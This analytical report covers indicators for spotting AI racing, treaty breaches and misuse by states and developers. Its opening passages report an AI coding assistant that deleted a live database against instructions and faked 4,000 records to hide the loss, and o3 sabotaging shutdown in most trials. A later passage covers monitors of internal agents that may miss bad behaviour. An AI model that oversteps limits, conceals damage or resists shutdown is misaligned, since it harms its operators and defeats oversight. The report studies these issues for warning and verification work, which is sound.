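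The scale is hard to apply even to their own cases. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, then created more than 4,000 false user records, which hid the loss. They find three indicators in this event, which involved both concealment and harm, so it meets several conditions for Level 4. But they also call it isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2. They don't make clear whether meeting one condition is enough. Anyone who writes such a scale should test it on past cases and check that two readers assign each case the same level.

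Researchers can place an AI model in the same situation repeatedly, as Palisade Research did with OpenAI's o3, which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. They can't do this with a government or a company, so estimates for institutions have to come from history and judgement, and the laboratory level of the scale has no equivalent.

Behaviour that is alarming in software can be normal in an institution. Every company acquires resources, keeps some of its reasoning from outsiders and resists being shut down. An indicator for an institution therefore needs to be listed with a possible innocent explanation, which the seven indicators lack. It also needs to name a decision-maker, because a rogue department calls for a different response from an order by the head of government.

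Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, however, could show leaders deliberately changing a project's purpose. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) grades twelve traces of AI systems escaping control by how feasible each is to collect and how much it would reveal. It rates these records high for feasibility and medium for value, but as signs of an institution gradually letting an AI system exceed its role rather than of a deliberate change. The grades draw on published research and 14 expert interviews, and nobody could test them on a real case because none has been confirmed.

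### What makes an indicator good

An indicator must above all distinguish between the hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio must be far from 1. An analyst can check this before collecting any data by asking how often the event would happen if the innocent explanation were true. Many indicators on a first draft fail this test. For example, a new power line to a data centre is a poor indicator because every data centre needs one.

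An indicator must also be something the watcher can observe. Grabo thought an indicator belonged on the list even if collectors would probably miss it, since they might get lucky. That is right for a reference list, which is easy to lengthen. It would be a mistake for the shorter list used to trigger an alarm, because a government might be reassured by not seeing something it could never have seen.

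An observable event is useful for warning only if it comes early enough to allow a response. Suppose an indicator appears nine months before the feared act, the report takes three months to reach an analyst, and the government needs four months to respond. That leaves two months for debate. But an indicator can also come too early. The American agencies dropped some very early signs, such as the start of a large submarine programme, because their connection with any particular war was too doubtful.

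The agencies also stopped sorting indicators into long-range and short-range ones. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, then waited for more than three months. The Soviet Union completed all its preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt of 1956 in a few days. A lead time should therefore be a range, and analysts should use it to judge how quickly they must act, not to predict the date.

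A good indicator is also hard to fake, which rules out easy gestures such as publishing a safety policy. Signs of guilt can be faked too. Bollinger and colleagues give a low value to activity at a pace no human could sustain, such as days of uninterrupted software changes, because it is easy to mimic.

Finally, indicators should be independent of one another, especially when analysts combine several into one probability. The heat from a building, its electricity use and the number of cooling units on its roof all measure the size of the same data centre, so they are not three independent indicators.

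Few indicators pass every test, so a useful list combines indicators with different strengths. A secret order to falsify records separates the hypotheses very well, but outsiders will seldom see it. Chip purchases come early and are easier to see, but innocent actors make them too.

### Whether to publish the list

Publishing a list of indicators lets the watched party study it, which can make an indicator useless. For example, a campus turning away outside customers had a likelihood ratio of 3. If the managers of a secret programme learn that analysts are watching for this, they can keep a few customers to avoid suspicion. Once secret campuses turn customers away no more often than ordinary ones, the ratio falls to 1.

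But publishing an indicator also changes what innocent actors do, and this can make the indicator better. Suppose that 50 percent of states with a secret project refuse inspectors access to a large site, and so do 10 percent of states without one, mostly out of habit. Refusal is then 5 times as common among states with a project. After publication, innocent states have a reason to let the inspectors in or offer another way of checking, so their refusal rate might fall to 2 percent. States with a project find it harder to change because the inspectors would discover it, so their rate might fall only to 40 percent, making refusal 20 times as common among them as among innocent states.

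So watchers should generally publish the indicators that a guilty actor would find hard to avoid and conceal the rest. Unlike a secret list, a published one can deter guilty actors and reassure others. An actor who knows what would give it away may decide not to try, and an innocent actor knows how to prove its innocence. Outside experts can also correct a published list, for example by pointing out an overlooked innocent explanation.

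Jan Goldman, who edited Grabo's book, wrote in his preface that studying indications could make Americans more aware of the messages they send to potential adversaries, and so help them "preserve an element of surprise for ourselves". An adversary who read a published list of indicators would likewise learn what its own actions reveal.

Secrecy is not a complete protection either. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) is marked "For official use only", but anyone can now read it on the Arms Control Law website. The report also did not settle the argument about how the Agency assesses states, since member states asked for clarifications, which the Agency issued a year later. A treaty body needs its members to accept its conclusions, so it probably has to publish its general method and most of its indicators, though it can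 still withhold exact thresholds and sources. An intelligence service can conceal more, but it should date its list of indicators and deposit a copy with someone outside the team, so that nobody can rewrite the list after the event.

### A worked example: breaking a limit on training

Suppose a group of states agrees to declare any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, and an analyst says of one member, "This state will break the limit." The treaty and the thresholds and times below are invented.

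Analysts first need to restate the suspicion as a hypothesis with an actor, an act and a date. Here, the hypothesis is that within 18 months the government, or a developer acting on its orders, will complete an undeclared run of more than 10²⁷ operations. This doesn't cover a developer that cheats without the government's knowledge, a case that would need a separate list of indicators.

A large and secretive computing programme could have at least three other explanations. The state's companies may be adding chips to serve customers. Its armed forces may be running smaller models that the treaty allows but that they want to keep secret. Or the government may be hedging, which means preparing to train quickly if the treaty collapses, without having decided to break it.

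The analyst then maps the routes the state could take, as a nuclear inspector would. The state could use a declared campus and pretend the chips were answering customers' questions. It could also build a site in secret, or rent chips abroad through a front company. A secret site would have to be large. Finishing 10²⁷ operations in six months would take about 81,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. At the Ulanqab campus's ratio of power to chips, those chips would need about 146 megawatts. A site with a tenth of the chips would need five years, well past the 18 months.

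Buying chips, laying power lines and hiring engineers also happen under the innocent explanations, so the analyst drops these general events. That leaves six events that are more specific. The lead time is the time between the event and the point when the run passes the limit.

| Indicator | What counts as seeing it | Innocent explanation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips disappear from the records | Known purchases exceed the chips at declared sites by 40,000 H100-equivalents, after allowing for errors in both counts | Chips in storage, resold or broken | 9–24 months |
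| Leading engineers vanish into one project | At least 5 of 30 people named in advance leave their posts for the same undisclosed employer | A start-up that wants secrecy; lawful military research | 9–24 months |
| The state blocks access to a large site | It refuses two inspections in six months and offers no other way to check | Protection of military or commercial secrets | 6–18 months |
| An undeclared site draws power like a data centre | A steady load above 100 megawatts, with large cooling units and no identifiable user | Cryptocurrency mining; a factory | 4–9 months |
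| A declared campus clears out its customers | Two customers independently confirm that they had to leave, and power use stays high | One new client has rented the whole campus | 4–6 months |
| Officials order false computing records | An authenticated order, or two witnesses with direct access who do not rely on each other | An operator hiding fraud or illegal chip imports | 1–6 months |

The indicators on this list vary in how well they meet the tests. The false records separate the hypotheses best, but the watcher may learn of them too late or never. The missing chips are an early sign, but they are hard to count. Cottier and Bye's estimate for the Horinger campus alone has an interval more than 100,000 H100-equivalents wide, so unless the state opens its records, the watcher can't rule out that a gap of 40,000 is only error. The missing chips and the undeclared site are not independent,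 because a company hiding illegally imported chips would produce both.

Hedging is the hardest explanation to exclude, because a government preparing for the treaty's collapse might also stockpile chips and gather its best engineers in secret. Those two indicators help to distinguish a breach from commercial growth, but they are weak evidence that the government has decided to cheat. An order to falsify records would be stronger evidence of that decision, so an analyst who sees the early indicators should look for such an order.

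The analyst should also check that the list covers every route. If the state divided the run among ten secret sites, each would draw about 15 megawatts, far below the threshold for suspicious power use. The list covers renting abroad even less well, because the chips would sit in another country's declared data centres under another company's name. Of the six indicators, only the missing engineers would be likely to appear. The analyst would need a seventh indicator, such as a new customer with no known business renting tens of thousands of chips, and the cooperation of the chips' foreign owners.

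## Indicators that a state is racing or preparing misuse

Under the hypothetical treaty, governments could watch for members breaking the limit or refusing inspectors. No such treaty exists, so a government that suspects a rival today must rely on what it can see without the rival's permission. There are six kinds of indicator: chip purchases, data centres and their power supply, the movements of researchers, budgets and procurement, leaders' statements, and obstruction of inspection. Chips and buildings are the easiest for outsiders to count. Speeches and purchase requests are harder to count but more closely tied to decisions.

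### Chip purchases and diversion

A state that buys AI chips is acquiring capability. If it gets them by diversion (routing them to a buyer barred by the seller's government), it is also accepting some trouble and risk. Since 2022 the United States has required an export licence for the highest-performance chips and has by default refused licences for China, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks.

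Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

Shipping records reveal a much smaller part of it. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 450 chips at roughly $30,000 each. A single importer, Megaspeed, brought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS found that it has a network of owners who may have ties to China.

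Chip diversion is weak evidence of what the chips are for. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes the chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek complaining that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. A company in that position has the same reason to buy smuggled chips as a secret state programme does. The Decoder, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports plans for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips across 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai. The operators named the chips in their project documents, which they would be unlikely to do if the whole project were meant to be secret.

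The final buyer is more informative, because a chip at a weapons institute is better evidence of military use than one at a cloud company. C4ADS found that most of the institutions buying restricted chips had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. But public institutions tend to publish more of their contracts than private companies do, so a search of contracts will find many public institutions. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, call state involvement in Chinese AI "ubiquitous", and an indicator that fits nearly every organisation has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

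Watchers can also compare the world's total supply of chips with the chips whose owners are known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper calls these units "chips", but they are probably H100-equivalents, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

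Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. This would put a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a million H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed could still finish the earlier example's run of 10²⁷ operations in about 15 days. The number of untraced chips matters for any joint slowdown. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for instance, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Such a plan could fail if either government could hide enough chips to continue development alone.

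*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on tracking chips from the factory and less on searching for secret data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and better methods of distributed training will let many small sites work as one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, has very few firms. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors with access to these firms could follow each new chip to its destination. They would still need to search for data centres to find chips that are already in unknown hands.

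### Data centres and power supply

Analysts recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what this equipment looks like at different sizes and how many ordinary buildings also have it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows from outside | Chance of detection if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a building of about 2,000 square metres | Good, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
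| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Much lower, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Close to none, because 43 percent of American commercial buildings have similar units |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open study. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, and an intelligence agency with better images may do better. The detection rate also doesn't measure how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres. In a hypothetical search of a million industrial buildings, wrongly flagging one in every 1,000 would give analysts 1,000 false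 leads to check.

A second method is to look for data centres in electricity records. A data centre draws power at a steady rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also draw steadily. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Worldwide, there are somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate one by one, but a site of 0.1 megawatts can't be picked out from millions of ordinary customers. The method also requires access to the records, which a utility in a rival state won't provide. Aircraft and drones have a similar limitation because, unlike satellites, they need permission to fly or have to do it covertly.

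All these odds assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Concealment lowers them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. How much concealment lowers the odds depends on what intelligence agencies can do with all their sources combined, which the public can't know.

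Whether this level of detection is good enough depends on how much computation the watcher considers dangerous. In the earlier example, ten secret sites of about 15 megawatts each, just large enough for satellites to detect well, could together break a limit of 10²⁷ operations. But Koopmanschap and Barten found treaty proposals with limits as low as 10²⁴ operations. About 81 H100-equivalents could break that limit in six months, and they would fit in the container.

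A state with less efficient chips needs more electricity for the same computing power, which makes its sites easier to see. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, but the Ulanqab campus uses 1.8, by Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, 10 megawatts would run only about 5,600 H100-equivalents.

Better detection doesn't make a large data centre stronger evidence of intent. To support the view of Strider and SCSP that the Chinese build-out is a state campaign, an analyst would need evidence that wouldn't be expected from commercial growth alone, such as a campus larger than its customers could fill or a ministry paying for power that no company is using.

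### Researchers who move or fall silent

If a group of leading researchers all move to one institute, or all stop publishing on a subject, they may have joined a secret programme. Most researchers who do these things have ordinary reasons, such as a better-paid job at a company that forbids publication, or a new interest. This indicator is more direct evidence of intent than a building is, because somebody chose those particular people for a purpose, but analysts have to follow thousands of careers to notice the pattern.

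Hannas and his co-authors designed a "watchboard" at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, to show who in China was taking what steps towards general AI. By general AI they meant software that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it matches a human being.

The core was a relational database of organisations, people and the connections between them. The team began with about 30 Chinese organisations in three fields: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and devices that connect brains to computers. They added speakers at conferences on artificial general intelligence since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors they found by searching Chinese journals for keywords. Then they merged different spellings of the same name and removed errors. From the cleaned records, an analyst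 could map who worked near whom, published with whom and cited whom.

The team wrote three lists to help find new material for the database. The first had 31 general indicators, including secret programmes, suspicious procurement, movements of known researchers, and the "disappearance" of researchers or whole lines of research. The second had 20 research topics. The third had keywords in English and Chinese, which the team wanted to keep to between 100 and 200. Software periodically searched for the keywords in the database, a large collection of scholarly papers, and news and web pages. It sent any matches to an analyst, who decided whether they mattered.

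The lists measure progress in AI better than they measure racing. For example, both the first and the second include AI safety research. This research is a fair sign that a laboratory takes powerful AI seriously, but a careful laboratory would do more of it than a reckless one, so it would be evidence against racing. Anyone using these lists in a warning system would have to consider how often each item would occur without a race.

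Hannas and colleagues report one early success and one failure. The success was Xiamen University, whose programme on artificial general intelligence had dropped out of an international survey in 2017. In 2021 the team found a new AI institute there, staff who spoke of working towards general AI, and joint papers with major developers, including 93 with Tencent and 46 with Huawei. They did not find an active programme of the kind they were looking for, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference". That reading favours their hypothesis more than the evidence warrants, since any decent computer science department publishes joint papers with technology companies.

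The team missed the warning signs in Wuhan, and this failure is more instructive. By mid-2021 the city had an AI computing centre and a project with Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build a platform for general AI. One school at Wuhan University had published more AI papers in Chinese journals than any other organisation in 2015, and ranked second in 2020. A Wuhan professor had also won a state grant of $10.2 million, almost 90 times the average for similar projects, but the team had left it out of their totals because it was so unusual. A warning system should examine such outliers first, even though excluding them is good practice in ordinary statistics.

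The watchboard was still a pilot in 2022. Hannas and colleagues asked for about eleven staff to run it properly, at least five of them skilled in Chinese, because most of the useful material is not in English.

### Budgets and purchase requests

A budget shows how much a state is spending, and sometimes on what. It becomes evidence of intent when the buyer has to describe what the product will do. For example, 1,000 chips could serve almost any purpose, but software that puts one person's face on another person's body has relatively few uses.

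China's military publishes many descriptions of this kind to attract bids from companies that have never worked for it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, another CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 of the military's AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

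One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system", which would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a library of samples. It would let users replace the faces in a video with others from the library and generate whole scenes with sound. Another request was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and others combined such systems with loudspeakers and drones for propaganda. A further request was for a system to study people's online behaviour and find ways to influence them. These requests come close to *misuse* as defined here, because it is hard to think of a lawful military purpose for, for example, portable deepfake systems in Tibet.

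Most of the requests are more ambiguous. The military asked for models to predict tides and fog, and for maps of underwater noise. A fishing fleet could use these, but they also help to find American submarines. Probasco and colleagues reasonably assume a military purpose because the military is the buyer, but a navy also needs to know about fog in peacetime. The Chinese word for "target" in some of the requests about space can also mislead, because it may mean any object that a sensor detects rather than something to shoot. Many armed forces want AI to help with targeting. The United States has its Maven Smart System, and Ukraine has Delta. Armies routinely prepare for war, so a request for such a system is poor evidence that a government plans to start one.

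A request also shows only what the military wanted. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the systems worked or whether the military adopted them. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The sample contains no classified documents, so the most secret projects are missing. The requests have since disappeared from the internet, and the study does not cite individual documents, so an outsider would have to ask the team for details to check the translations.

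Even so, the study found a buyer's own account of what it wants a system to do, which satellite images can't provide. Human sources and intercepted messages can also provide this, and *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) argues that human sources will become more important as AI fills the other channels with noise.

### Leaders' statements and doctrine

Leaders often announce their ambitions. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to gain a "first mover advantage". The website of one Chinese research institute lists 13 occasions between May 2018 and November 2020 on which President Xi praised AI. Such statements show an official goal and may lead to a good deal of spending, but racing differs from ambition in how fast a leader is prepared to go and what he would sacrifice on the way, which the statements don't show.

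Governments also make grand statements for other reasons, such as pleasing voters or telling provincial officials where subsidies will go. Analysts can judge how much weight a statement deserves by checking which other subjects get the same treatment. Between 2012 and early 2022 China's Politburo, the top body of the Communist Party, held about 70 study sessions, and only three dealt with a specific technology: AI in 2018, blockchain in 2019 and quantum computing in 2020. Observers did not take the blockchain session as evidence of a crash programme, so the AI session is weak evidence of one by itself.

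Translation matters more for this indicator than for any other. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* is the standard translation of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. But Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the phrase refers to the search for more broadly capable AI, which may or may not reach human level. If a translator always writes "AGI", English readers may think an official who wants more useful software is trying to build superhuman AI.

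Military doctrine is usually more specific than a speech. Chinese military theorists write about "cognitive domain operations", which aim to wear down public morale and influence foreign leaders' decisions, in peacetime as well as war. Many military theorists' ideas are never put into practice, but the Chinese military also asked companies for tools that would do what these theorists describe. The doctrine and the purchase requests together are stronger evidence than either alone. They are not fully independent, though, since an officer writing a request may copy fashionable phrases from the doctrine.

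### Obstruction of inspection

A state that refuses inspectors may be protecting ordinary military or commercial secrets. Refusal is stronger evidence of racing or preparing misuse if the state had agreed to admit inspectors and the inspectors had offered a method of checking that would protect those secrets.

At present neither condition holds for AI, so a refusal today has little value as an indicator. Hannas and colleagues saw "little chance" that China would allow direct safety inspections of its AI infrastructure. They may well be right, but China would be just as likely to refuse if it were not racing.

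Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin at once if governments agreed to them in a treaty. Inspectors would count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Six of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand to see a site it finds suspicious. Interviews with staff would also help, because people who worked at a site would still know what they did there even if it was empty on the day of the visit.

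Obstruction of inspections is stronger evidence of concealment when it forms a pattern. A two-day delay may mean that a state is hiding equipment or that its bureaucracy is slow. But if the state admits inspectors to nine sites and always finds a reason to refuse the tenth, the tenth is the site to watch. Small delays are worth recording because they may reveal such a pattern, even though no single delay would justify an alarm.

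### Is China racing for artificial general intelligence?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of its commissioners, said that China was racing towards AGI. If he was wrong, an American programme intended as a response to a Chinese one might instead cause China to start one.

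Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, disagrees with this view of China. He told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many industries and services, rather than to achieve AGI (Chan, 2026). He pointed to national programmes such as the 2017 plan and the more recent "AI Plus". Chan relies on what the government has published and paid for, which is better evidence of purpose than the size of the buildings. But the government could publish the same policies while also running a secret programme.

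*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), by John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas, argues that a crash programme becomes attractive once scientists understand a problem well enough to draw up a clear plan for solving it. Before that, extra money achieves little because nobody knows what to build. Afterwards a state can greatly shorten the work by spending more, and its interest in openness and cooperation may fall suddenly. The state's choice depends on whether it believes this point has come, so an analyst should want to know what scientific advisers are telling the Chinese government. When Hannas and colleagues surveyed Chinese AI researchers in 2020, the generalists were evenly split on whether AGI would take five to ten years or longer. Opinions may have changed a good deal since chatbots became popular.

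The evidence of 2026 is mixed:

- The smuggling that Epoch AI and C4ADS describe shows that Chinese buyers badly want more compute. Both a racer and a growing industry would.
- The military's purchase requests show wide interest in applications, including existing models such as DeepSeek's. This fits Chan's account, although nobody would expect to find a secret AGI programme in a public tender with a six-month deadline.
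- China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimate, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about a seventh of Epoch AI's world total. A shortage of chips limits what China can do, and is not evidence of what it wants.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating China as one actor. Several Chinese organisations have said openly that they want to build general AI. Alibaba's research academy announced in 2021 that it aimed to have the world's leading AGI model, and the Wuhan platform had a similar purpose. These ambitions don't show that the state has ordered a crash programme, just as OpenAI's don't show that the US government has.

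On the public evidence, Chan has the better case. There is good evidence that some Chinese companies want AGI, but not that the Chinese state is racing for it. The state could still be racing, because most of these indicators would look much the same either way. How Beijing divides its chips is a better test. A state that mainly wants AI throughout its economy will spread its chips among many companies and services, while one racing for AGI would eventually have to take chips from paying customers and give them to one or two projects. A shortage makes that reallocation more painful and easier to notice. None of the 2026 studies reports such a reallocation.

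The evidence, which covers chips, buildings and speeches, bears only on speed and not on safeguards. Showing that China was racing in the full sense would require evidence that its developers or officials had dropped precautions they would otherwise have taken.

### The same indicators applied to the United States

According to Hannas and colleagues, China has run a network for collecting foreign scientific information from open sources since 1958, with a staff of about 100,000 and a focus mainly on the United States. If its analysts applied the same six indicators to the United States, they would easily find signs of racing or preparing misuse.

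| Indicator | What a Chinese analyst could point to | What an American might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Washington has refused China the best chips by default since 2022 | The aim is to keep them from China's military |
| Data centres | American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones | They have more customers |
| Researchers | Leading American developers keep their training methods secret | They are protecting them from competitors |
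| Procurement | The Pentagon uses Maven to support targeting | Every advanced military is buying such systems |
| Statements | The president says that whoever wins AI wins | He talks like that about many things |
| Inspection | No Chinese inspector may count the chips in an American data centre | No treaty requires it, and China doesn't admit Americans |

American writing about AI would make the suspicion worse. Anthropic, in an essay about two possible futures for 2028, states that democracies "must lead" in AI and warns against letting China catch up. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, calling for a new, heavily secured data centre and a counterintelligence effort that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries", which in practice could include preventive sabotage. Together with the commission's 2024 recommendation, these documents would give Beijing fairly convincing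 evidence for its suspicion.

An American reader can fairly object that a company's essay is not government policy and that Congress often ignores commissions. The same objection applies to the Chinese professors and provincial officials quoted in Western reports. Analysts can weigh each piece of evidence by the authority behind it, giving the most weight to money already spent, somewhat less to a leader's order, and very little to an adviser's proposal. They have to apply the same weights to both countries.

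Comparing a foreign state with one's own is also an easy way to test a list of indicators, because analysts usually understand their own government better. If an indicator is present at home and they are sure it has an innocent explanation, they should assume that it often has one abroad too, and lower its likelihood ratio. They should also consider that the indicator may be accurate for both countries. Based on the president's own words, a Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that the United States was racing.

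## Indicators that a developer is racing or that its leaders plan misuse

If the United States is racing, a few private companies are doing most of it, because they train the leading American models. Most of the evidence is inside those companies, and the managers who would have to answer a regulator's questions are themselves under suspicion.

Racing and planned misuse by leaders need separate indicators because either can occur without the other. Managers may race with good intentions, perhaps because they think a rival would be more dangerous with the same model. At another company, the chief executive might allow a year of testing for every model while secretly keeping a version that served only him. An analyst who looked only for skipped tests could detect the racing but would miss the secret version.

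### Testing time and unreleased models

Shorter safety testing is the indicator closest to the definition of racing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. The company used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, while contractors safety-tested GPT-5 for three weeks. But these figures measure different things. The three weeks are how long METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses advanced models, had access to GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI may have tested the model for longer itself.

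A developer may also shorten testing for good reasons. It may now automate tests that people used to run by hand, or the new model may differ little from one it has already tested. The length of testing is therefore a poor indicator unless the analyst also knows which tests the developer planned, which it completed, and who decided to drop the others. If the testers asked for another month and a manager refused because a competitor was about to release a model, that is strong evidence of racing.

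Another possible indicator is a growing gap between the models a developer sells and those it uses internally. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and even then Anthropic released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Later in the year METR found three more unreleased models at Anthropic, which had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders who ignore such models can misjudge a developer's pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

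Rushed releases and a wide gap between a developer's internal and public models can contradict each other as indicators of racing. Testing each model for longer widens the gap, while rushing models out narrows it. An analyst who treats both short and long delays as signs of racing will therefore suspect every company.

The reason a developer delays a model's release matters more than the length of the delay. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, which would have helped attackers. Delaney and colleagues expect it to become more common for developers to keep models that speed up AI research to themselves to avoid helping competitors. An analyst can distinguish these motives by finding out what the model does before its release. The delay is a safeguard if the model is mostly undergoing tests, but if thousands of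 copies are already building its successor, the developer is using it to speed up research without waiting for the tests.

### What Anthropic's 26 percent measures

Developers can also speed up by handing more of their research, and more of the compute for it, to AI systems. Anthropic published figures on this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's research work on a scale that Epoch AI designed and Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

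Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. The company based these ratings on internal records, including messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

The rise looks especially sudden because the index has steps. For example, a drop from five human corrections in February to one in August might be enough to move a task from "collaborates" to "leads". If many tasks were close to the boundary, a moderate improvement in the model would cause a large jump in the index.

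The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated the speed separately during an 11-week investigation, and found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

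This is good evidence that Anthropic is moving faster, but not that it is giving up safeguards to do so. A bank that had AI write most of its software just to save money would score highly on the same scale.

Anthropic's figures on safeguards are harder to interpret. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. These figures could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed most of their bad behaviour. To find out, somebody would have to plant known bad actions and count how many the monitors caught.

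Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6 percent of its AI research compute in one week of July. For research done by AI, the share was about 12 percent. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs people more than chips. An analyst would need to know whether the share is rising or falling, and one week of data can't show that. If safety's share fell while Claude led more and more of the research, both trends together would be better evidence of racing than either alone.

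*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that are closer to this question. They are meant to show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people can still oversee research as it gets faster. The measures include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing equipment, instead of staff, as well as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

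### When a company reports on itself

Anthropic chose to publish the index, which makes it harder to use as evidence of racing. The company says it did so because the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Investors may like a product that helps build its own successor. Publishing the figures is some evidence against *hidden* racing, because a company trying to conceal a race would be unlikely to advertise them, but a company racing openly might publish them with pride.

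The company also decides what to measure and how. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A regulator could improve on this by agreeing the measures and publication dates in advance, so that a missing figure would itself be a warning sign.

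Staff estimates are another weak source of evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey of employees was too small and its questions too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are bad at estimating how AI affects their productivity. By the autumn, employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR's estimate of the company's progress had less than doubled.

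Analysts who accept the same productivity survey can also disagree about how close a developer is to doubling its overall pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate, and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough.

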